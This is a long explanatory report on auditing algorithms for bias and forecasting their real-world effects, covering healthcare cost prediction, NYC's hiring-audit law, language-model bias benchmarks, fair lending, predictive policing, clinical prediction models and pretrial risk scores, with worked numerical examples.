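The best-known case involves a commercial tool that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The tool predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so a test of those predictions would have found little bias. But the health system spent, on average, about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions.

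The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with a second outcome, the patients' actual health. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers estimated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers also trained new models on the same data, changing only the target each model predicted. When a model predicted total cost, Black patients made up about 14% of its highest-risk group. When it predicted the number of active chronic conditions, they made up about 27%. The target is one of the easiest parts of a system to change before release.

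An assessor can look for this problem by asking how each outcome gets into the records and who might be missing from them. The assessor can then look for another outcome that different people recorded, as the evaluators of the child-abuse tool described earlier did with hospital data. For the hiring tool, the employer might compare managers' ratings with sales figures or work test results. If women do as well as men on the work test but get lower ratings, a model trained on the ratings will undervalue women, even if it predicts the ratings accurately.

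### Testing without data on groups

Many organisations do not know the race or ethnic background of the people their systems assess, and privacy law may prevent them from collecting it. They can still test for some kinds of bias with a method that searches for groups instead of starting with predefined ones.

*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines bias in an algorithm that the Dutch agency for student finance used from 2012 to 2023 to give students risk scores. The audit covered more than 250,000 students and used an "unsupervised" tool, meaning that users don't specify which groups to compare. The tool sorts people into clusters with similar characteristics and flags clusters whose results differ from everyone else's. It might find, for example, that young students on vocational courses who live near their parents get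 high risk scores three times as often as other students. Experts then have to work out who those students are and whether there is a good reason for the difference.

The Dutch results pointed to disparities between students whose families came from outside Europe and all other students. Those disparities were already known, so the researchers could tell that the tool had found something real, which made the algorithm a good test case. The results are weaker evidence that the tool would find a bias nobody suspected, because an auditor who already knows about a bias can more easily recognise a suspicious cluster.

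The method also produces false alarms. If an auditor checks 20 clusters, each with a 5% chance of looking unusual by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A simple precaution is to find the clusters in half of the data and test them in the other half. The method will miss a bias against people who are spread evenly across the clusters, because their results are averaged with everyone else's in each cluster. Holstege and colleagues reasonably offer the tool as a starting point for discussion among experts.

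### What New York requires of hiring tools

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

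The auditor calculates selection rates and their ratios, which the city calls impact ratios, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law does not require the auditor to find out who was qualified, so the audit cannot reveal unequal error rates. The audit does not cover age or disability either.

New York City's Local Law 144 sets no limit on how biased a hiring tool's results can be. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women score above the median a third as often as the most successful groups. An employer that published this ratio of 0.33 would have complied with Local Law 144, although it might face a claim under other discrimination laws.

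For tools that give scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. Few employers interview half of their applicants, so this count can miss a gap in who gets interviewed. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 50 applicants with the highest scores, and 40 of them are men, the ratio at the employer's actual cut-off is 0.25.

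A different problem is that one person's result can greatly change the ratio for a small group. In another of the city's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.79 against White men. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, but they must still publish its selection rate and number of applicants. This avoids drawing a conclusion from one person's result, but it regularly leaves out the same groups. Gerchick and colleagues found that auditors often reported no ratios for Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. Pooling several years of data would be better where the tool has not changed.

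### What reviewers found in New York

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 that had posted audits and 13 that had posted notices for applicants. These numbers are hard to interpret because an employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or may not use such a tool.

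Gerchick and colleagues searched for audits for more than a year and, by November 2024, had found 116 in 44 reports. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. Of the 25 reports from 2023, the team found a 2024 successor for only 13. Some employers had posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, erasing the earlier results, so comparing the two years required a saved copy of the first audit.

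Just over half of the audits (53%) included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. An audit that compares more groups is more likely to produce a low ratio by chance, so the 53% does not mean that half of the tools discriminate. It does show that audits with unfavorable results were published.

The quality of the data is a more serious concern. The law lets employers use invented test data when they lack enough real data, and 16% of the reports did so. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Such a test provides no information about the tool, because the tool did not produce the scores. Most reports used real data, but the law also lets employers rely on data pooled from several companies, and readers often could not tell how much of it came from the company that posted the report.

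Information on sex or race was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits. To find out how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have if all the unidentified applicants belonged to it. In the city's worked example, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 White applicants (52%), which gives an impact ratio of 0.84. The tool also assesses 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected them all, the Black selection rate would be 170/640, or 27%. If it selected them all, the rate would be 420/640, or 66%. The true impact ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

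With this method, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. The method assumes that the unidentified applicants all belong to one group, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is extreme. When they instead assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%. Even so, reporting a ratio of 0.84 without the range gives readers more confidence than the data support.

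In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of the law by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had particular trouble when an employer neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), and these employers' tools most need outside attention.

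The city promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department also has a new commissioner, more money and more staff, and in November 2026 WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* warned businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement in general. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but those audits would still not have to measure error rates or use the employer's actual cut-off.

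### Whether general bias tests predict bias in a task

Language model developers cannot run an audit for every employer that might use their model, so they usually publish results from general bias benchmarks. One of the most popular is BBQ, which asks questions such as whether a girl or a boy is better at maths and checks whether the answers follow stereotypes. An employer choosing between models would like to know whether the one that scores better will also treat applicants more fairly.

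Early research suggested that bias measured in a model might not predict bias in the systems built from it. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021) studied word embeddings, an older technology that represents each word as a list of numbers. They measured how closely the embeddings associated certain words with men or women, then used the embeddings to build systems that detect hate speech or work out whom a pronoun refers to. They found no reliable relationship, in English or Spanish, between bias in the embeddings and bias in the finished systems.

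In *Bias in Language Models* (2025), Lum, Anthis and colleagues asked a similar question about chat models. For their standard test, they gave a model the start of a sentence about each of 40 occupations, such as "accountant is", and measured whether the next word was more likely to be male or female. They then had the models write bedtime stories, short profiles of imaginary customers and exercises for English learners about people in the same occupations, and counted how often the person was a man or a woman.

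The results were scored in three ways. Suppose a model makes the character female in 27 of 30 stories about nurses and male in 27 of 30 stories about engineers. The gap between the male and female shares is 0.8 for each job, so the average distance from equality is also 0.8. The average lean towards men is zero, because the two gaps cancel out. The stereotype score is 0.8, because both gaps match the usual stereotype. The same model can therefore appear unbiased or heavily biased, depending on which score a developer reports.

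Lum and colleagues compared the standard test with each of the three writing tasks, using each of the three scores. The nine rank correlations averaged 0.12 and ranged from −0.39 to 0.57. A correlation of 1 would mean both tests put the models in the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship. The writing tasks also correlated only weakly with one another, averaging between 0.04 and 0.18, so a model that wrote balanced bedtime stories might still write stereotyped customer profiles.

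These correlations are imprecise because only seven models have results on both kinds of test. With seven models, a rank correlation must be almost 0.8 before chance is an unlikely explanation. The study is good evidence against relying on the standard test to choose a model, but it cannot rule out a moderate relationship between the two kinds of test.

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They gave four models sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun, and measured how much more often each model linked "he" than "she" to each occupation. They measured this once from the probabilities the model gave to possible continuations, and again after turning the same sentences into multiple-choice questions. The correlation between the two sets of measurements was at least 0.94 for every model.

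The studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues | Lum and colleagues | Sivakumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Word embeddings | Seven Llama-2 and Flan-PaLM models | Two Llama 3 models, Falcon 40B and a Mistral model |
| General test | Links between words | Next word after an occupation | Probabilities of two possible answers |
| Task | Detecting hate speech and interpreting pronouns | Writing stories, profiles and exercises | Answering the same questions as multiple choice |
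| Same measure in both? | No | Similar formulas, applied to different kinds of text | Yes |
| Main correlation is across | Embeddings | Models | Occupations within each model |
| Result | No reliable correlation | 0.12 on average | At least 0.94 |

Sivakumar and colleagues argue that earlier researchers found weak correlations partly because they used one measure for the model and another for the task. The criticism is reasonable, since two measures can disagree even when the bias is the same. But their solution made the two tests very similar. Their result shows that a bias persists when the model is asked a question in a different format, but not whether it persists when the model does a different job, which is what an employer needs to know.

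The high correlations also do not show that the bias stayed the same size. Suppose a model's lean towards men is 40 points for carpenters, 20 for lawyers and −20 for nurses, and prompting cuts these to 20, 10 and −10. The bias has halved, but the two sets of numbers are perfectly correlated. Something similar happened with the larger Llama 3 model, whose average bias fell from 22% to 10% when the researchers asked it questions directly. An employer could use the general test to learn which occupations to worry about, but not how large the gaps would be.

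A high correlation across occupations also wouldn't help a buyer choose between models. Every model may associate nurses with women, which contributes to a high correlation, while the models with the strongest associations in one test have the weakest in another. This explains part of the disagreement between the two studies, but probably not all of it. Lum and colleagues also compared occupations within the Llama-2 models and still found no consistent relationship between the standard test and the writing tasks. The difference between answering a short question and writing a story also seems to matter.

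Gender may also be an unusually favourable case. Sivakumar and colleagues tested other kinds of bias with questions from a version of BBQ. The correlations were at least 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion, but as low as 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality in some models. The researchers also tried several instructions meant to reduce bias, and none worked consistently across models, tasks and groups.

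If a model links nursing to women in a general benchmark, an employer should check for the same link in its own use of the model. These results suggest that employers should run their own tests even when a benchmark shows no bias, because a general test can't establish that a model is unbiased. All of this evidence comes from researchers' experiments on models that newer ones have since replaced. None of these studies followed a deployed system to see whether a benchmark had predicted the system's effects on the people it assessed.

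### Hiring tests with realistic details

Tests can be closer to real use than the ones above. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) ran eight models through 12 tests in areas such as medicine, law and recruitment. In the recruitment test, models accepted or rejected CVs that differed only in details of the applicants' identity. The researchers concluded that low bias in one area does not predict low bias in another.

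In the published scores, the rank correlation between the recruitment test and BBQ is about 0.83, so an employer who chose a model by its BBQ score would have done fairly well. But most of this correlation comes from three small Llama models that did badly on both tests. Among the other five, which an employer would be more likely to consider, it is only about 0.24. The correlation between the recruitment test and a test based on human rights cases is about −0.92, so the fairest models in hiring were nearly the least fair in law. These figures are rough because there are so few models, but a single fairness score would clearly have hidden large differences between the tests.

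Mekky and colleagues combine the 12 results into a single score, giving tests in high-stakes areas three times the weight of the least serious ones. They report that this weighting changes the ranking of the models considerably. However, the "unweighted" scores in their comparison match the BBQ results alone. A plain average of all 12 tests gives nearly the same ranking as the weighted score, with only models with close scores changing places. Weighting by severity is still a reasonable idea, but an employer would learn more from the recruitment result alone.

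Even a recruitment test can leave out details that change the result. Earlier studies had suggested that simply telling a model not to discriminate could remove the bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had several commercial and open models decide which applicants to interview. They added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed between groups by up to 12%, despite the instructions against bias.

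When these gaps appeared, they favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. An employer that tested only for bias against women would have missed them, so a test should look for gaps in both directions. Removing names from the CVs would not have fully solved the problem, because the models could also infer an applicant's background from clues such as their college. The researchers had more success altering the models' internal workings to suppress information about race and sex. This usually reduced the gap to below 1%, but customers of a commercial model seldom have the access it requires.

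An employer can apply the lesson without special access by testing the whole system it plans to use, including the real job advert, its own instructions and its real cut-off. Suppose it takes 1,000 old CVs and makes two versions of each, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. The tool passes both versions of 150 CVs, only the man's version of 60 and only the woman's version of 30. So it passes 21% of the men's versions and 18% of the women's, a gap of 3 points with a margin of error of about 1.9 points. With 1,000 different CVs for each sex, the margin would have been about 3.5 points, and the same gap could easily have been due to chance.

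A test with paired CVs finds only the bias that comes from the name. If the tool marks people down for a career break, both versions of a CV lose the same number of points and the test shows no gap, even though more women than men take such breaks. To find that bias, the employer has to run the tool on unaltered applications from men and women whom recruiters have independently judged to be qualified, and compare the true positive rates. It should repeat both tests whenever the model, the instructions or the cut-off changes. A tool that does well on old applications can still be biased on new ones, as Amsterdam found when it piloted a welfare model it had adjusted to be fair.

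## Estimating effects on people once decisions change

Bias tests compare a model's outputs for different groups, but the decisions based on those outputs are what affect people. A bank's model can predict repayment equally well for everyone, and the resulting loans can still leave some borrowers worse off. Decisions also determine what data an organisation collects next, so an early mistake can distort later predictions. To forecast a system's effects, an organisation has to estimate how staff will use the outputs, how people's lives will change as a result, and what would have happened otherwise.

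### How a loan can lower a borrower's credit score

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled what happens to credit scores after a bank lends. In their model, a borrower who repays gains 75 points and one who defaults loses 150. If p is the probability of repayment, the expected change is:

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

A loan leaves a borrower's expected score unchanged when p, the probability of repaying, is 2/3, and reduces it when p is lower. A borrower with an 80% chance of repaying gains 30 points on average, while one with a 50% chance loses 37.5.

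Suppose 100 people from a disadvantaged group apply for loans. Of these, 40 have a 90% chance of repaying and 60 have a 50% chance. If the bank lends only to the 40, the group's average score rises by 21 points. If a fairness rule leads the bank to lend to all 100, the average falls by 1.5 points, because the losses among the other 60 outweigh the gains among the 40.

Liu and colleagues tested three lending policies on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. The first maximised the bank's profit, the second did so while lending to Black and White applicants at equal rates, and the third did so while keeping true positive rates equal for the two groups. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, equal lending rates lowered the average score of Black applicants. When a default cost ten times as much, the bank lent more cautiously and equal lending rates no longer lowered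 the average. The other two policies did not lower it in either case.

Maximising profit avoided this harm because the bank was more cautious than its borrowers needed it to be. If a default loses the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, it breaks even only when 80% of borrowers repay, while the borrowers' threshold is about 67%. A lender that earned enough from fees to profit from likely defaulters would not have this reason to be cautious.

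The model leaves out some effects of refusal that could change the result. It treats an applicant's score as unchanged on average after a refusal, and it omits other harms, such as having to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. Liu and colleagues also found that fairness rules are more likely to help if the bank underestimates how many people in the disadvantaged group would repay.

Using the model also requires knowing how repayment and default change a borrower's score. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) offers a method that does not need a formula for this change, but the method still needs data on the later effect, such as borrowers' savings.

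### Feedback loops in policing

A decision can also determine which mistakes an organisation can discover. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues studied this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), using a model of one police officer and two neighbourhoods. Each day the officer visits one neighbourhood, chosen at random with odds that depend on each one's recorded crimes. Any crime the officer finds is added to the record and makes a return visit more likely, while crime in the other neighbourhood goes unrecorded.

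Suppose the officer records every discovered crime correctly, and a visit has a 10% chance of uncovering a crime in neighbourhood A and an 11% chance in B. If visits were proportional to crime, B would get about 52% of them. But Ensign and colleagues proved that the officer will eventually spend almost all their time in B. If the two crime rates are identical, the long-run split depends on luck and on the initial records, so the data may never show that the neighbourhoods are the same.

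The researchers also simulated the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded drug incidents, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rates. Based on those rates, 56.7% of patrols should have gone to the first area, but the simulated system ended up sending all of them there. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

A predictive policing system can correct for uneven patrols by discarding a larger share of the crime records from places that police visit often. Suppose officers make 900 visits to A and 100 to B, and each visit has a 10% chance of uncovering a crime. They will record about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. If the system keeps 10% of the records from A and 90% of those from B, it is left with about nine from each, which correctly reflects their equal crime rates. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing tool, this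 correction brought the predictions close to the true ratio of crime between areas, though they remained noisy.

The correction assumes that officers are equally good at finding crime in both places. If they search more people per visit in A, the corrected data will still exaggerate crime there. The study also did not measure patrols in a real city, so it shows how a loop can arise but not how often police departments have created one.

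A benefits office could create the same loop by investigating only claimants with high fraud scores, since it would then find fraud only among them. It can guard against this by also investigating a small random sample of all claims. This takes staff time and inconveniences some honest claimants, but it provides evidence about people the office would otherwise not investigate.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

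Feedback makes the policing model's predictions wrong, but in medicine a prediction can harm patients and look more accurate as a result. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example of a hospital that wants to reduce radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model to predict who will survive six months and reserves treatment for patients with the best prospects, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the people it would have helped.

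An example with invented numbers shows why ordinary monitoring could miss this. Suppose there are 100 patients with each type of tumour. When the hospital treated everyone, 70 patients with slow tumours and 50 with fast ones survived six months. Radiotherapy does nothing for slow tumours, so 70 of those patients still survive under the new policy, but only 30 with fast tumours do. The policy therefore causes 20 more deaths within six months.

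Hospitals often judge such models by the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In this example the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because withdrawing treatment has widened the gap between the two groups. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better.

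If doctors give preventive drugs to patients whom a model rates at high risk of a heart attack, and the drugs work, fewer of those patients will have one. The model's predictions will then look less accurate, and the hospital might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

Checking calibration would reveal a change in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicts 50% survival for fast tumours but only 30% of those patients survive. But the check would also flag a model that had improved survival. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simple case with one yes-or-no feature, that a model can be well calibrated both before and after release only if it changed no treatments, or changed them only where treatment made no difference, so a model that stays calibrated may not have helped any patients.

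Calibration is still a reasonable goal for an impact forecast. The hospital's mistake was to predict survival under the old treatment policy and then change the policy. It should have predicted each patient's survival with and without radiotherapy, and then compared patients' actual outcomes with and without the model, ideally in a live trial.

### Performative prediction

Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In *Performative Prediction* (2023), Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give two examples. A video that a website predicts will be popular gets a prominent place and therefore more views. A forecast of light traffic attracts drivers, which can make the forecast wrong. A score that nobody sees or acts on has no such effect, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) overstates the case when it argues that performative effects occur whenever a prediction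 concerns people.

The standard formula is:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

Here θ is the model's parameters, and D(θ) is the population of cases and outcomes that results from using the model. The performative risk, PR, is the model's average error on that population, so it takes the model's own effects into account. An ordinary test before release uses a fixed set of past cases, which assumes that using the model will not change the population.

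A developer can reduce performative risk by predicting people's behaviour better or by making their behaviour easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering. A video website can learn what viewers like, or it can steer them towards a narrower range of videos. Both make its predictions more accurate, but viewers might object to being steered.

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining the model. Under some mathematical conditions, repeated retraining settles on a model that no longer needs to change, because it best fits the data its own use produces. A different model might still make fewer errors on the data that its use would produce. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible in principle, however much predictions influence events, but finds that such predictions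 are often undesirable. An organisation that cares about people's health or income therefore has to measure those things directly.

### Simulating the effects on past cases

Before release, an analyst can estimate a system's effects by running it on past cases. The analyst works out which decisions would have been different, estimates what would have happened to the people involved, and adds up the changes. This is inexpensive and puts nobody at risk, but estimating what would have happened is difficult because the records contain only the outcome of the decision actually made. For example, a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

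Suppose a court's records contain 1,000 defendants with the same age, charge and criminal history. Judges released 800 before trial, and 160 of them (20%) missed a court date. Judges may have jailed the other 200 because of something the records leave out, such as a plan to leave the state. An analyst who applied the 20% rate to those 200 would predict 40 more missed dates if judges released them too, but if half of them would have missed court, the true figure is 100.

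Analysts can get better estimates by comparing judges if the court assigns cases at random, so that each judge sees similar defendants. Suppose that out of every 100 defendants, a strict judge releases 80, of whom 12 miss court, and a lenient judge releases 90, of whom 16 miss court. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, the ten additional people account for four missed dates, a rate of 40%. This rate applies only to people whom the strict judge would jail and the lenient judge would release. Both judges would jail the remaining ten, so the analyst has to try several assumptions about how often they would miss court and report the range of results.

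The analyst must also predict how often staff will follow the system's advice. Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims a year, and a new tool would recommend immediate payment for 6,000 of them. Caseworkers already pay 4,000 of those immediately, so the tool can speed up at most 2,000. If caseworkers followed every recommendation and each of those 2,000 claimants got their money 14 days sooner, the average gain across all claimants would be 2.8 days. If caseworkers followed the tool in only one in ten of those 2,000 cases, the average gain would be less than seven hours.

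Staff may also follow advice more often for some groups than for others. Suppose a tool recommends immediate payment for equal shares of two groups, but caseworkers accept 60% of these recommendations for one group and 40% for the other. The tool would pass a bias test that compares recommendation rates, but the office would still pay one group faster. A simulation should therefore cover several acceptance rates, including rates that differ between groups.

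### Simulated gains from pretrial risk scores

Courts provide some of the best evidence on whether such simulations are right. In many parts of the US, judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial see a score for the risk that the person will miss court or commit another crime. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on these scores and similar ones for sentencing.

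The best-known simulation is by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who trained an algorithm on past cases and estimated what would have happened if it had made the release decisions. They used random assignment to judges to deal with selective labels, as in the example above. They also chose a setting where judges were legally required to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, which made it easier to compare the judges' decisions with the algorithm's predictions. The algorithm could have reduced failures to appear in court, their main measure of "crime", by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%, while also reducing racial disparities.

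These gains depend on the algorithm's recommendations replacing the judges' decisions. In real courts, judges keep the final say.

### What happened when judges saw the scores

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson observed that despite heated debate, there was virtually no evidence on how risk scores affected jailing, crime or racial disparities. Her study of Kentucky helped fill that gap. Judges there could already consult risk scores, but a June 2011 law required them to consider the scores when first setting bail. The law also made release without payment the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants and required judges to give a reason for departing from it.

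The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of defendants released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect. More than half of this increase had disappeared by the start of 2016 as judges returned to their earlier habits. An evaluation that stopped after the first year would have greatly overstated the lasting effect. Because this was a comparison over time, other changes in Kentucky could also have affected the result. The new default was also introduced together with the requirement to use the scores, so the scores may not have caused all of the initial rise.

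Albright used the same law in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* and found that judges did not follow the recommendations equally for Black and White defendants. Judges were more likely to override a recommendation to release a moderate-risk defendant if the defendant was Black, according to Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices*, which attributes the 2019 finding to Stevenson. Judges seem to have found the same label more worrying when the defendant was Black. Testing the scores alone could not have revealed this bias, because it arose from how judges used them.

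The Kentucky study differed from Kleinberg and colleagues' in its algorithm, courts and outcomes, so its results do not directly test their forecast. Virginia offers a closer comparison, because researchers both simulated and observed the effects of one sentencing tool there. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if judges had followed all of the tool's recommendations, sentences would have been shorter and imprisonment lower, with slightly more reoffending. In practice, judges often departed from the recommendations, and the tool's influence declined over time. In an earlier brief on both states, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) wrote that the effects of such tools "depend crucially on how judges use them".

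Some evaluations have been more favourable. Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial Reform in Mecklenburg County Leads to Increased Pretrial Release* reports on a study of more than 60,000 people in the North Carolina county. The study found less use of money bail after the county adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used pretrial score, with no increase in missed court dates or new crime. Arnold Ventures funded the development of the PSA. The county also trained judges and changed other policies, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 studies of risk assessment that found lower rates of imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

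### Randomised trials and recent evidence

The first randomised trial of the PSA, in Wisconsin, compared cases in which judges saw the score with cases in which they did not, 1,891 in all. Judges who saw the score followed its advice about 70% of the time, but error rates did not differ significantly between the two groups of cases. A high rate of agreement is weak evidence of influence, since judges might have made many of the same decisions without the score.

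*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, covering 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties, in which chance determined whether the judge saw a defendant's score. This makes it possible to separate the score's influence from agreement that would have occurred anyway. The paper's figures imply that judges made the decision the score recommended in about 42% of cases when they did not see it and about 48% when they did. Seeing the score therefore changed, on balance, only about one in ten of the decisions that would otherwise have gone against its recommendation. A simulation that assumed judges always followed the score would have overestimated the number of changed decisions about tenfold.

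The score still had some effect. Among defendants for whom it recommended release without cash bail, judges required cash from about 80% when they did not see the recommendation and 72% when they did. Within two years, police rearrested about 16% of all defendants whose cases were decided without the recommendation and 17% of those whose cases were decided with it. The difference was 0.8 points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the trial does not show that the additional leniency increased crime, but a small increase is possible.

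| Evidence | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Simulation in which an algorithm decides | Up to 24.7% less crime (mainly missed court dates), or up to 41.9% fewer people in jail |
| Kentucky | Comparison before and after a 2011 law | Release without bail up 13 points at first; over half of the gain gone by early 2016 |
| Wisconsin | Randomised trial, 1,891 cases | No significant difference in judges' error rates |
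| Utah | Randomised trial, 9,855 first arrests | Release without cash bail up from 18% to 24%; no clear change in rearrests |

Other recent studies help explain why judges respond as they do. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large US criminal courts and found that they used the scores strategically to manage competing institutional pressures. Angelova and colleagues (2025) studied 62 judges and found that some made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. Those judges seemed to make good use of details the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Others gave weight to facts that predicted little, such as an address in another state. Getting judges to follow the algorithm more often would help with the second group but could make the first group's decisions worse.

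Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. However, even the trials published in 2025 and 2026 concern an older kind of system. The PSA adds up points for nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal history. Staff might rely more on a language model that gives a fluent explanation for each recommendation, or on any tool that saves them work, so we can't assume they will always ignore most advice. An organisation can measure how much a tool changes decisions before deploying it by having some staff decide past cases with the tool and others decide the same cases without it.

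### The dispute over predictive optimisation

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues think these problems are serious enough that developers should have to justify their systems. *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) criticises systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then make decisions about that person based on the prediction. The researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 such systems and examined eight in detail, including COMPAS and tools for lending, hiring and child protection. They argue that people should treat any such system as illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids seven common flaws.

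Three of these flaws are familiar from bias testing and distribution shift: the model predicts the wrong target, performs unequally across groups, or is used on cases unlike its training data. For example, in some places that use the PSA, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data used to build the score, so its thresholds lead judges to detain too many people.

The other four flaws are that good predictions can lead to bad decisions, that people's futures are hard to predict, that people may change their behaviour to get a better score, and that those affected often cannot challenge the result. A proposed system for allocating kidneys would have prioritised patients likely to live longer after a transplant. This would have favoured younger patients, so people with failing kidneys would have had less reason to protect their kidneys. In the Netherlands, the use of an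 algorithm led to false accusations of welfare fraud against about 30,000 parents, often because of incorrect data that they could not contest.

Imai and colleagues' work supports the point that good predictions can still lead to bad decisions. A score for the risk of rearrest after release does not show whether bail would reduce that risk. Some defendants with high scores would commit another crime with or without bail. Others might reoffend because of bail, for instance if being jailed made them lose their job. Imai and colleagues propose scores that account for what would happen under each possible decision, but they have not built one.

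One of the weaker examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which Wang and colleagues cite to show that outcomes are hard to predict. Its developer, Epic, claimed an AUC of at least 0.76, but a 2021 study found only 0.63. However, a low AUC after release can also mean that doctors acted on the predictions and prevented some of the predicted harm, as van Amsterdam and colleagues note. Patients' outcomes would help distinguish a poor tool from a useful one. Wang and colleagues also chose their eight cases for their potential impact, so the cases cannot show how often predictive tools do more harm than good.

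The main reply is that the alternative to a flawed algorithm is usually a person, who has many of the same flaws and could make worse decisions about defendants. Human judges also have to predict the future, and their decisions may be just as hard to challenge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite asylum cases in which outcomes varied enormously between judges, even though cases were randomly assigned. Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk.

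Tools do not always make better decisions than people. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that the PSA's recommendations were wrong more often than the judges' own decisions and would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily on more people. Rambachan (2024) estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm make only the decisions affected by such mistakes improved the results, but whether it was better to let it make every decision depended on how one weighed jailing against crime.

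Existing decisions are the right starting point for a comparison, but their flaws alone do not justify using a tool. An agency could also improve its decisions by giving caseworkers more time, simplifying the rules or offering a better appeal. Wang and colleagues are right to place the burden of proof on developers when a mistake could deprive someone of freedom or income, since developers and agencies have the data and choose whether to go ahead. Developers should have to show that people fare better when staff use the tool than under the current process or a cheaper reform. It would not be enough to show that the tool predicts more accurately than judges do, because in Utah most of the judges who disagreed with the score did not change their decisions after seeing it.

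## Estimating how often a language model will misbehave in use

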